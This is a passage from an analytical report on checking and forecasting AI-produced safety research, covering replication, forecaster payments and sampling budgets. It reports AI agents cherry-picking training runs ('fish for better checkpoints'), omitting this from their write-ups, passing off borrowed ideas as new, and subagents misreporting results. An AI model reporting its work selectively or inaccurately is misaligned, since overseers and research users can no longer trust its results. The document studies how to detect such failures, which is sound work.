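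Outside the large companies, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as acceptable or borderline for a workshop and too weak for a main conference, but nobody compared those ratings with human decisions.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list an automated project on a central alignment problem. Its agents searched for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. An automatic test scored each attempt, and the agents outperformed a human comparison group. Organisers hardly need forecasts where such a test exists and measures the right thing, but much safety research has no such test.

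### Papers whose code ran and whose conclusions failed

Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents handle open-ended questions. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers, one question per agent. They then asked researchers who wrote the original papers to grade the results as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character.

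The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but their objections were specific. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that didn't follow. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

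The agents' record-keeping was much better. They supplied code to reproduce every result, and the team found no sign that they had hidden or invented results to make a paper more convincing. Subagents misreported results five times, and the agent coordinating them caught all five. Both papers would probably have passed a check that only re-ran the code.

Two rejections out of two are consistent with any failure rate from about 16% to 100%. A rejected paper can also contain true claims. In the persona project, the agent found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, which the team describes as potentially interesting. Verdicts on whole papers therefore don't give organisers an error rate for individual claims.

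### Results that a second run would not repeat

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the write-ups themselves were misleading. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time each to invent a training technique. It compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

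Both models had repeatedly trained near-identical versions, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new.

Reporting only the best of several training runs is an easy way to make a useless method look good, and it is hard to spot. If the method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points higher than the average run. Testing the saved model again will confirm the high score, because that particular model did score well. Only training it again from a new random start will show that the method does nothing.

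AI reviewers don't reliably solve the problem either. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool for reviewing papers, can't be trusted on its own. It identifies three kinds of failure by having reviewers look at the files behind a paper as well as the paper itself. The same tool recommended accepting early drafts of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' experts rejected. The agents' own review system never recommended acceptance, but it mostly gave a "weak reject", and the experts were much harsher. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether that system would have recognised a good one.

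AI models are improving quickly, and newer ones have since replaced those in both tests, so the failure rates may already be out of date, though probably not by enough to make checks unnecessary. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a further test with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in which no model met the standard for an employee.

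### What different checks cost

Re-running a study's code is now the cheapest way to check it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce published results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. The economics project described earlier, which processed 4,452 articles, shows that this can work on a large scale.

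Repeating an experiment costs more, but for AI research it can still be far cheaper than recruiting a thousand participants. In the persona project, one run of a fine-tuning experiment took about 7 GPU-hours, so ten new runs would cost about $350 at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour. But in research on training methods for large models, the computing for a single comparison costs thousands of dollars.

| Check | Time or price | What it can miss |
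|---|---|---|
| Re-running the code | Largely automated | Lucky runs, poor data, conclusions that don't follow |
| AI review of the paper | Free, or $60 for the paid tool that Kirgis and colleagues used | Problems visible only in the code and logs |
| Repeating a small fine-tuning experiment | About 7 GPU-hours per run | Whether the experiment measures the right thing |
| A fresh attempt at the research question by an agent | About $1,000 to $3,000 of model use, plus computing | A sound result that the agent fails to reproduce |
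| Repeating a large training comparison | Up to 3,000 GPU-hours, or thousands of dollars | Whether the result carries over to other models |
| Expert review | Days of a specialist's time | Depends on the expert |

The price of a fresh attempt is based on what the agents spent in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments. The two Claude agents spent a little over a third of their $3,000, and a GPT-5.6 agent that repeated one of the projects spent all of it in about two days.

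An AI agent that repeats an experiment from its description may fail even when the original finding is sound. Epoch AI also tried models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these models matched the original score. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, got several negative results and abandoned the attempt. If it had been the replicator, organisers might have recorded a working method as a failure.

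Forecasters would have to allow for such mistakes, as they do with human replicators. If an AI replicator confirms only 60% of sound findings and 5% of unsound ones, a forecaster who is 80% sure that a finding is sound should report a 49% chance of confirmation, which a reader could easily mistake for doubt about the finding. Organisers can measure the replicator's error rates by giving it findings that people have already confirmed or refuted. They can also have a person look at every failed replication, as long as they announce this rule before forecasting starts.

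Expert time is the scarcest resource. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which reduces the value of using it. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Expert verdicts also vary. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. If each committee makes independent mistakes, equally often in both directions, a disagreement rate of *d* multiplies the reward for careful reading by

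1 − 2*d*.

This is because random verdicts pull every best forecast towards 50%, and under the Brier score the value of reading depends on the square of how far reading moves the forecast. When *d* is 0.25, reading is worth half as much as it would be with a perfect check, so organisers would have to double either the payment or the chance of a check. A clear scoring guide, or a majority vote among several experts, would reduce *d* at some cost.

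### Safety claims with no agreed check

Many arguments about AI safety include predictions that nobody can test yet, for instance that a training method will keep working on much more capable models. Others rest on a disputed measure. A grader of the persona paper thought one of its measures might be circular, and repeating the experiment with the same measure wouldn't show whether it is.

In such cases, a check can look like the review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's risk report (METR 2026). METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its objections was to a survey about model use, because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. These are good reasons to doubt the report's argument, but they don't prove its conclusion false, and another careful reviewer might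 weigh them differently.

Organisers can still collect forecasts on claims like these if they name a judge and a precise question in advance, such as whether a particular panel will find that the evidence supports the conclusion. Forecasters would then predict the panel's verdict, as they predicted Elizabeth Van Nostrand's in the 2019 experiment. A proper scoring rule rewards them for reporting their honest forecast of that verdict, but gives them no reason to report any disagreement with the panel.

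### Can AI systems predict which findings replicate?

The SCORE programme made the first systematic attempts to automate the assessment of research claims. The Center for Open Science names three teams that built the systems, led by Pennsylvania State University, TwoSix Technologies and the University of Southern California. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The teams had designed the systems to predict experts' ratings. The systems reproduced the overall spread of those ratings to some extent, but apparently didn't learn what led experts to rate one claim above another.

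The Center for Open Science then invited anyone to predict whether research claims would replicate in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received hundreds of past replication results for training, along with the text of each new claim and, where available, its effect size and p-value. They could use language models or any other automated method and submit up to three sets of forecasts. The benchmark was a Brier score of 0.25, which a forecaster gets by forecasting 50% every time.

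| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with results | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams whose best entry beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth minus that of the bottom-rated fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports a median AUC of 0.53 for the first round and 0.66 for the second, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Replication Markets and repliCATS each had a median of 0.76, though on different and far fewer claims. In a blog post about the SCORE results (Jones, 2026), the science journalist who covered them for *Nature* writes that newer AI systems are doing far better than SCORE's machines did. The second round supports that, but the Center for Open Science wants Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies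 on automated forecasts.

The organisers show each team's best entry out of up to three, chosen after the outcomes were known. This makes every team look slightly more skilled than it is.

The third round is the most relevant to AI safety because its claims came from a new source. In the second round, teams could train on the first round's results, and both sets of claims came from SCORE. The third round used claims from a separate project on health behaviour, and confident forecasts of success were much too high. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had become used to replication rates about ten points higher, and warns against reading much into 41 claims. The prizes may also have contributed, because they went to the top three teams and, as the theory of contests predicts, a team that wants to finish first on so few claims has reason to exaggerate its forecasts.

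Forecasters of AI safety claims would start at an even bigger disadvantage, because no collection of several hundred checked safety claims exists for training. The first few hundred random checks would have to provide that training data.

### Markets that mix people and algorithms

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, tested whether people and algorithms do better together. In April 2023, 97 researchers traded on 30 SCORE claims from six fields. In the hybrid markets, they traded alongside simple algorithms trained on 402 past replications. Each participant traded in five markets and was paid a fixed $40 plus an amount determined by one market, drawn at random after trading.

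Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the hybrid markets mostly matched or beat the algorithms alone. They had a lower average error in four of the six fields. But the average error is a poor measure here, because it rewards exaggeration. Forecasting 100% for every claim would have produced an average error of 0.43, compared with 0.45 for the hybrid markets and 0.47 for the algorithms. The published prices give a less flattering picture when scored in other ways:

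| Traders | Claims | Right side of 50% | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only | 30 | 17 | 0.249 | 0.62 |
| People and algorithms | 30 | 16 | 0.246 | 0.65 |
| People only | 15 | 9 | 0.244 | 0.66 |

All three had Brier scores about as good as a constant forecast of 50%, and ranked the claims somewhat better than chance. There were too few claims for the differences between them to be meaningful. The algorithms were also much simpler than today's language models, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a hybrid market could do now.

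The algorithms priced all 30 claims between 61% and 76%, so they predicted that every claim would succeed, but 13 failed. Although many algorithmic traders took part, all were trained on the same 402 results.

### Forecasting the results of AI research

Almost all the evidence on forecasting AI research is indirect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Its choice was at least as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a promising experiment takes some of the same knowledge as predicting its result, but a forecaster also has to estimate how likely that result is, which the test didn't measure.

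People also find forecasting hard. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiments, they asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%, which was reasonable given that both papers failed. They were worse at predicting how the agents would fail. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and seven expected them to cherry-pick results, but the agents did neither. A forecaster who looked only for broken code and selective reporting would have missed the problems that made both papers fail.

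### When similar models write, forecast and check

Choosing at random which claims to check gives forecasters a reason to be honest about the result of a check. If the checker tends to miss the same errors as the system that did the research, an honest forecaster will predict that work with those errors passes.

Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 claims, of which 700 are sound, 200 have flaws that similar models recognise, and 100 have flaws that all of them miss. An AI checker passes 800 claims. A forecaster that misses the same flaws gives those 800 a probability of 100% and the others 0%, and gets a perfect Brier score of 0 against the checker's verdicts. Measured against the truth, its score is 0.10, because it gave 100% to all 100 claims with hidden flaws. A forecaster that noticed one of the hidden flaws and reported 10% would score 0.81 on that claim against the checker's verdict, where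 the worst possible score is 1.

Using models from different companies may not help enough. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Claude, it failed in nearly all the same ways. In Epoch AI's test, models from OpenAI and Anthropic both inflated their results by rerunning the same training. In both examples the models were doing research, and their errors might overlap less when they check it. Models can also catch one another's plain misstatements, as the coordinating agents did with their subagents.

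Asking more models adds little if their errors are related. If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.6, a hundred models are worth fewer than two independent ones.

People or very different methods therefore need to repeat some of the AI's checks. In the example, 100 of the 800 claims that passed are wrong. If experts re-examined 20 of the 800 at random, they would have a 93% chance of finding at least one wrong claim. They would need to re-examine many more to estimate the error rate precisely. They might also miss some of the same errors as the models, since the models learned largely from human writing.

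Developers can reward AI forecasters in training instead of paying them, which avoids several problems with paying people. The reward can be as large as developers like without requiring a cash reserve, and it can be negative without anyone having to collect a debt. Developers still need enough reliable results to train on, and the easiest way to get more is to have an AI checker produce them. But a forecaster trained on those results learns to predict the checker's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

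The danger grows if developers also reward the research system when its work receives high forecasts. Training will then favour whatever raises the forecasts, whether that is better research or more persuasive write-ups. If one model does both jobs, what it learns as a researcher can also affect its forecasts. Developers can reduce this risk by using a separate forecaster and leaving it unchanged while they train the research system.

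They also need to keep some independent results out of training to measure the forecaster's accuracy on claims it hasn't learned from. With 60 expert checks, they might train on 30 and test on the other 30. If the forecaster got 70% of the test claims right, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way.

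## How many claims to check, with a worked budget for AI safety research

A test on 30 claims has a margin of error of up to about 18 percentage points, whether those claims come from a pool of 1,000 or a million. But a forecaster's incentive to study a claim depends on how likely the organisers are to check it, and therefore on the share of claims they check. So organisers need to decide what the checks are for before deciding how many to buy.

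### Measuring the success rate

To estimate the share of claims that would hold up, *p*, to within *h* either way with 95% confidence, organisers need about

*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*)/*h*²

random checks. They don't know *p* in advance, but *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.25, so it is always safe to plan for a *p* of 0.5. A margin of 5 points then takes 385 checks, and halving the margin takes four times as many. The size of the pool makes little difference unless the checks cover a large part of it:

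| Margin of error | Checks for 1,000 claims | Checks for 10,000 claims | Checks for 100,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 88 | 96 | 96 |
| 5 points | 278 | 370 | 383 |
| 2 points | 707 | 1,937 | 2,345 |

A project with 10,000 claims and one with 100,000 need almost the same number of checks for a 5-point margin of error, but each claim's chance of being checked is 3.7% in the smaller project and 0.38% in the larger. If a forecast costs $5 of work and that work improves the expected Brier score by 0.05, the top payment must be about $2,700 in the smaller project and about $26,000 in the larger to meet the effort condition.

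### Rare failures and unreliable sources

Some organisers mainly want to rule out a particular kind of failure, such as invented data. If a share *f* of claims has the problem, *n* random checks will all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* is 1%, that probability falls below 5% after 299 checks. So if 300 checks turn up no failures, organisers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For *n* checks with no failures, this upper bound is about 3/*n*. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

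*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. Clean results provide very little evidence about rare problems. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tests or in 0.05%. After 520 clean tests, they should still give the higher rate a 44% chance. If the higher rate were below about 1 in 70,000 and the lower rate were half that, even 100,000 clean tests would not halve the odds of the higher rate. Kaur concludes that in such cases organisers should look for more revealing tests instead of running more of the same.

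Finding an unreliable source takes fewer checks, but organisers have to repeat them for each source. If an AI research system gets 10% of its claims wrong, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one error. Checking 50 such systems this way takes 1,450 checks. One failure is weak evidence that a system is unreliable, because a good system that is wrong only 2% of the time still has a 44% chance of failing at least one of its 29 checks.

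### Telling skilled forecasters from lucky ones

Every check scores everyone who made a forecast on that claim, so organisers can compare many forecasters with the same checks. After only a few checks, though, differences in score are mostly luck. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the difference between their average Brier scores after *n* checks has a standard error of at most δ/√*n*. If they typically differ by 10 percentage points, the standard error is at most 0.01 after 100 checks, so a difference smaller than 0.02 is weak evidence that one forecaster is better.

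MacKay also compares a perfect forecaster with one who is always 10 points off, on questions with a true probability of 50%:

| Checked claims | Forecasts each person must make if *q* is 2% | Chance that the worse forecaster scores better |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,250 | 31% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 400 | 20,000 | 2% |

Picking the single best forecaster from a large field is harder still. In the simulated contests in David Aldous's *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), the winner could easily be the 100th or 200th best forecaster.

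*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates how many resolved forecasts it takes to show that an AI forecaster is better than a market price, if its forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 points. An 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02 in the Brier score requires 348 forecasts, and the same chance of detecting an advantage of 0.01 requires 1,392. By the same formula, about 100 checks would usually be enough to distinguish the careful reader of the earlier examples, who says either 0.72 or 0.28, from someone who always says 0.5.

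### Checking some claims more often than others

If organisers check some kinds of claim more often than others, the raw share of checked claims that hold up is misleading. In the earlier example with easy and hard claims, that share was 57%, but only 50% of the whole pool would hold up.

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a general correction in 1952. Organisers divide each result by the claim's check probability, add up the quotients and divide by the number of claims:

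estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if checked claim *i* held up and 0 if it failed. This is the same division that inverse-probability payment uses, so organisers who keep a record of the probabilities can use it both for payments and for statistics.

The estimate can go badly wrong if the number of checks is left to chance. Suppose organisers flip a separate weighted coin for each of 3,000 claims, with a 2% chance of a check. They expect 60 checks but could easily get 68. If all the claims would hold up, the formula then puts the success rate at 113%. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) recommends a method that in effect repeats all the coin flips until exactly the planned number of claims is selected. It proves that in large samples this is never less precise than independent flips with the same check probabilities, and can be much more precise.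 When the probabilities differ between claims, repeating the flips changes those probabilities slightly, so organisers have to adjust the coins' weights to compensate. If all the claims in a class have the same probability, organisers can draw a fixed number from each class instead.

Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of checks among classes so as to estimate the overall success rate most precisely. With unequal costs, the number of checks in a class should be proportional to

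*N* · *S*/√*c*,

where *N* is the number of claims in the class, *c* here is the cost of one check, and *S* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which measures how much the outcomes vary. A class gets twice as many checks if it has twice as many claims or if its checks cost a quarter as much. *S* is 0.5 when half the claims hold up and 0.3 when 90% do, so organisers should check predictable classes less.

Organisers can apply the same idea to individual claims and check those with uncertain forecasts more often. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which uses this approach to choose which administrative records people should review, points out that the formula underestimates the likely error if a forecast is confident but wrong. For example, a forecast of 98% has a typical error of 0.14 if it is calibrated, but 0.62 if the true probability is 60%. In the second case, organisers would check such claims less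 than a quarter as often as they should.

A minimum check probability for every claim limits the harm from poor targeting. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) mixes the targeted probabilities with a uniform one. If organisers can check 2% of claims and give the two equal weight, every claim has at least a 1% chance of being checked. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) derives a mixture that is never less precise than either uniform checking or the original targeting. The minimum also keeps any one result from carrying too much weight in the estimate, and without it forecasters would not have a reason to be honest about every claim.

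### Using forecasts to save checks

Forecasts on unchecked claims also help organisers estimate how many claims hold up. Organisers can take the average forecast over all the claims and correct it by the average error on the checked ones, a method known as prediction-powered inference. Suppose forecasts average 70% over 10,000 claims. On the checked claims they average 71%, but 62% of those claims hold up. The forecasts on checked claims were 9 points too high, so the organisers estimate that 61% of all 10,000 claims hold up. Even a bias that all the forecasters share doesn't distort the result, because the random checks measure it.

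How many checks this saves depends on the correlation ρ between forecasts and outcomes. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with plenty of forecasts, the number of checks needed falls by the factor 1 − ρ². The table applies this to the 385 checks for a 5-point margin:

| Correlation | Comparable forecasts | Saving | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
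| 0.28 | AI forecasts with an AUC of 0.66 | 8% | 355 |
| 0.45 | Human forecasts with an AUC of 0.76 | 20% | 307 |
| 0.58 | Prices in the four pooled replication markets | 34% | 255 |
| 0.80 | None so far | 64% | 139 |

(The AUCs are medians from the second round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge and from Replication Markets. Converting them to correlations assumes bell-shaped forecasts and a 50% success rate.)

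These savings assume an unlimited supply of forecasts. At a correlation of 0.58, the exact formula gives 259 checks with 10,000 additional forecasts and 284 with 1,000.

Cheap checks can also serve as forecasts. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out how often to pay for an expensive rating when a cheap one is available for every item. Suppose half of all conceptual arguments would convince an expert panel. A panel verdict costs $3,000, and an AI review costs $2 and disagrees with the panel 20% of the time. The paper's formula sends about 5% of the reviewed arguments to the panel. If the disagreement rate reaches 25%, the formula drops the AI review and sends every argument to the panel. This undervalues the AI reviewer, because the formula uses its verdicts unadjusted. Chen, Guo and Li first shrink the cheap ratings according to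 how reliable they are, so even a reviewer that disagrees 25% of the time would save a quarter of the panel checks.

Checking uncertain claims more often can save more than checking all claims at the same rate. In their best case, Zrnic and Candès needed over 80% fewer expensive labels than a method without predictions. The extra saving depends on how much the forecasts vary in confidence. If half the forecasts are 95%, half are 50% and all are well calibrated, organisers should check the uncertain claims 2.3 times as often, which requires about 13% fewer checks than uniform checking. Replication forecasts are rarely as confident as 95%, so organisers should expect a smaller saving.

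### A month of 10,000 safety claims

Suppose AI systems produce 10,000 testable safety claims a month, and organisers can spend $500,000 a month checking them. They sort the claims into three classes. An AI agent can test a re-runnable result by repeating the original training from new random starts. A new experiment needs new data or a new implementation. For a conceptual argument, a panel of experts decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The numbers of claims, success rates and costs in the table are assumptions, loosely based on the costs reported earlier.

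| | Re-runnable result | New experiment | Conceptual argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per month (assumed) | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Success rate (assumed) | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of a check (assumed) | $100 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Checks under Neyman's rule | 1,013 | 142 | 38 |
| Checks with a 5% minimum | 500 | 150 | 50 |
| Check probability | 8.3% | 5% | 5% |
| Total cost of checks | $50,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
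| Payment scale *B* | $240 | $400 | $400 |
| Margin of error for the success rate | 3.5 points | 8 points | 14 points |

The 5% minimum comes from the forecasters' pay. Suppose companies run AI forecasters, and a careful forecast costs 50 cents in computing and improves the expected Brier score by 0.05 over reporting the class's past success rate. The organisers want to pay twice the cost of the work, or $1 per forecast on average. They pay *B* times the past rate's Brier score minus the forecast's, so a forecaster who repeats the past rate earns nothing. For pay to average $1, *B* must be $1/(0.05*q*), or $20/*q*.

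This payment can be negative. On a new experiment, a forecast of 80% earns $84 if the claim holds up and loses $156 if it fails, and a wrong forecast of 100% loses $300. If the organisers want to cap the loss on a claim at $300, *B* can't exceed $400, and the check probability can't be lower than 5%. A deposit of about $175,000 would cover a forecaster who was completely certain and wrong about all 700 checked claims. The expected pay is $10,000 a month for each forecaster, or $100,000 for ten, on top of the verification budget.

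With this minimum, the organisers have to check more new experiments and conceptual arguments than Neyman's rule recommends, which leaves money for only half as many re-runs. The margin for the overall success rate, which would be 68% under these assumptions, rises only slightly, from 3.3 points to 3.5. For the same money, the organisers could check about 520 claims drawn at random from all 10,000, with a margin of 4 points.

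The minimum takes up 300 of the 500 re-runs. The organisers can direct the other 200 at the results they consider most important or most doubtful, as long as they divide each payment by that claim's probability of being checked. They can't do this for new experiments and conceptual arguments, because the minimum takes up every check.

### What 700 checks can detect

The organisers would have about an 80% chance of noticing a 7-point fall in the overall success rate from one month to the next. To be as noticeable, the fall would have to be 16 points for new experiments alone and 28 for conceptual arguments alone. If the organisers also use forecasts that have a correlation of 0.45 with outcomes within each class, the overall margin shrinks from 3.5 points to 3.1. The correlation has to hold within classes because the organisers already know that re-runnable results succeed more often than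 the rest, so a forecaster gets no credit for knowing it too.

A month's checks could be enough to compare forecasters quite well. If all ten forecasters forecast every claim and their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, the checks can distinguish average Brier scores about 0.008 apart.

Comparing the systems that produce the research is much harder. With 50 systems, each gets about 10 re-runs a month. If one system invents data in 10% of its re-runnable results, and a check always exposes invented data, the organisers have a 65% chance of catching it in the first month. Raising that chance to 95% would take 29 checks, or about three months.

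Random checks would miss most rare mistakes. If the organisers found no invented data in any class, there could still be up to about 36 cases among the re-runnable results, 60 among the new experiments and 58 among the conceptual arguments. If five of the new experiments contained a dangerous mistake, the chance of checking at least one of them would be 23%. Organisers who worry about such mistakes should therefore set aside money to examine every claim on which an important decision depends.

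All of these figures assume that the checks are accurate, and the month-to-month comparisons also assume that claims fail independently. Here is how the main results change under less favourable assumptions:

| Assumption | Margin for the overall success rate | Payment scale *B* for a new experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 3.5 points | $400 |
| Claims share errors, and organisers use the rate to predict next month's | 4.0 points | $400 |
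| Claims share errors, and organisers check whole batches | 9.0 points | $400 |
| Checks are wrong 10% of the time, with known error rates | 4.5 points | $625 |
| The same, with error rates estimated from 200 double checks | 7.1 points | $625 |
| Ten times as many claims for the same money | 3.5 points | $4,000 |

### When claims share errors

Claims from the same AI system may all depend on one faulty dataset or measure. Suppose the claims come in batches of 20, and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.3. If the organisers draw claims individually at random, the margin of error for this month's success rate doesn't change, because the draw picks from good and bad batches in proportion to their numbers.

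Checking whole batches is tempting, since the organisers could set up the code once and use it 20 times. But each further check in a batch partly repeats what the earlier ones revealed. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's "design effect", which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to several texts by the same writer, multiplies the variance by

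1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of checks in a batch and ρ is now the correlation between claims. With 20 checks per batch, the factor is 6.7, so 700 checks in 35 whole batches are worth only about 104 independent ones. Whole batches would make sense only if they cut the cost of a check by more than a factor of 6.7.

Shared errors also matter when organisers use this month's results to predict next month's, because the new batches will have different faults. With single draws, a checked re-runnable result has on average 1.6 other checked claims in its batch, which raises the variance by about half. The organisers don't need to guess the correlation within batches in advance, because *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error formula that measures it from the results.

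A weak correlation across all claims reduces the information from checks more than a strong correlation within small batches does. If all claims made with the same AI model have a correlation of just 0.05, checking any number of them gives no more information about work done with a different model than checking 20 independent claims would. Organisers should therefore be careful about applying an old success rate after research systems switch to a new model.

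Forecasters also share errors, which limits how much organisers gain by adding more forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities and found that the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the measure. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. To raise the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, a project would probably do better to improve one forecaster than to add nine similar ones.

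### When checks are sometimes wrong

Suppose a check gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, for sound and unsound claims alike. If 68% of claims are sound, then 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.1, or 64.4%, will pass. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction that recovers the true rate:

(share that passed + *b* − 1)/(*a* + *b* − 1),

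where *a* is the chance that a sound claim passes and *b* is the chance that an unsound one fails. Here it gives (0.644 − 0.1)/0.8, or 68%. But dividing by 0.8 also magnifies random error, so a 5-point margin takes 601 checks instead of 385. If checks were wrong 30% of the time, it would take 2,401. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as *a* + *b* − 1 gets small.

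The organisers also have to estimate how often their checks are wrong, and uncertainty in that estimate can reduce precision more than the errors themselves do. If they give 100 sound claims and 100 unsound ones a second, much more reliable check, more than half of the variance in the corrected success rate would come from uncertainty about the error rates. Lee and colleagues show how best to divide the double checks between sound and unsound claims. In this example, the best split is about 136 sound claims and 64 unsound ones, but it reduces the margin of error only from 7.1 points to 6.9. A checker's error rates should change slowly, so the organisers could instead estimate them more precisely by combining double checks from several months.

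A check that wrongly fails 10% of sound claims can't show that failures are rare, because about 30 of every 300 sound claims will fail it. Organisers therefore need to recheck every failed claim with a better method. Missing real failures matters less. If a check misses 10% of them and raises no false alarms, organisers need 332 checks with no failures found, instead of 299, to bound the failure rate at 1%.

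For forecasters, a 10% error rate in the verdicts reduces the value of careful work by 36%, so the payment scale has to rise by 56%. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts would lower the error rate from 10% to about 3%, but repeated AI checks are unlikely to be independent. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), three agents based on the same model resolved 1,499 forecasting questions. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third, whose instructions were different, on about 100. Varying the instructions therefore seems to make verdicts somewhat more independent, though different methods or human checkers would probably help more.

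### Ten times as many claims

If the systems produce 100,000 claims a month and the verification budget stays at $500,000, the organisers can still afford 700 checks, enough to estimate the overall success rate as precisely as before. If the number of dangerous mistakes rises from five to 50, the chance of checking at least one stays at about 22%, but the organisers would probably miss all 50 instead of all five.

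Incentives become much more expensive. The check probability for a new experiment falls to 0.5%, so *B* rises to $4,000 and the largest possible loss on one claim rises to $3,000. At $1 per forecast, ten forecasters would cost $1 million a month, twice as much as the checks. If the organisers kept *B* at $400, a careful forecast would earn 10 cents on average and cost 50 cents to make, so forecasters would have no reason to do the work.

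The organisers could restore the original check probabilities by spending $5 million a month on checks. More cheaply, they could collect forecasts on only 10,000 of the 100,000 claims, chosen at random, which would restore the original budget but leave the other 90,000 without one. They could also hire two forecasters instead of ten, since similar AI forecasters add little to one another. If the computing for a careful forecast became ten times cheaper, the original payment scales would again be enough.

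### Running the draw

The calculations depend on the check probabilities being what the organisers say they are. They also depend on nobody being able to change a claim or a forecast after learning what will be checked. The order of the steps protects both:

1. Fix the claims. The organisers publish a numbered list that gives each claim's wording, its class, the test it has to pass and who will run the test. They also say how they will settle forecasts if a check can't be finished.
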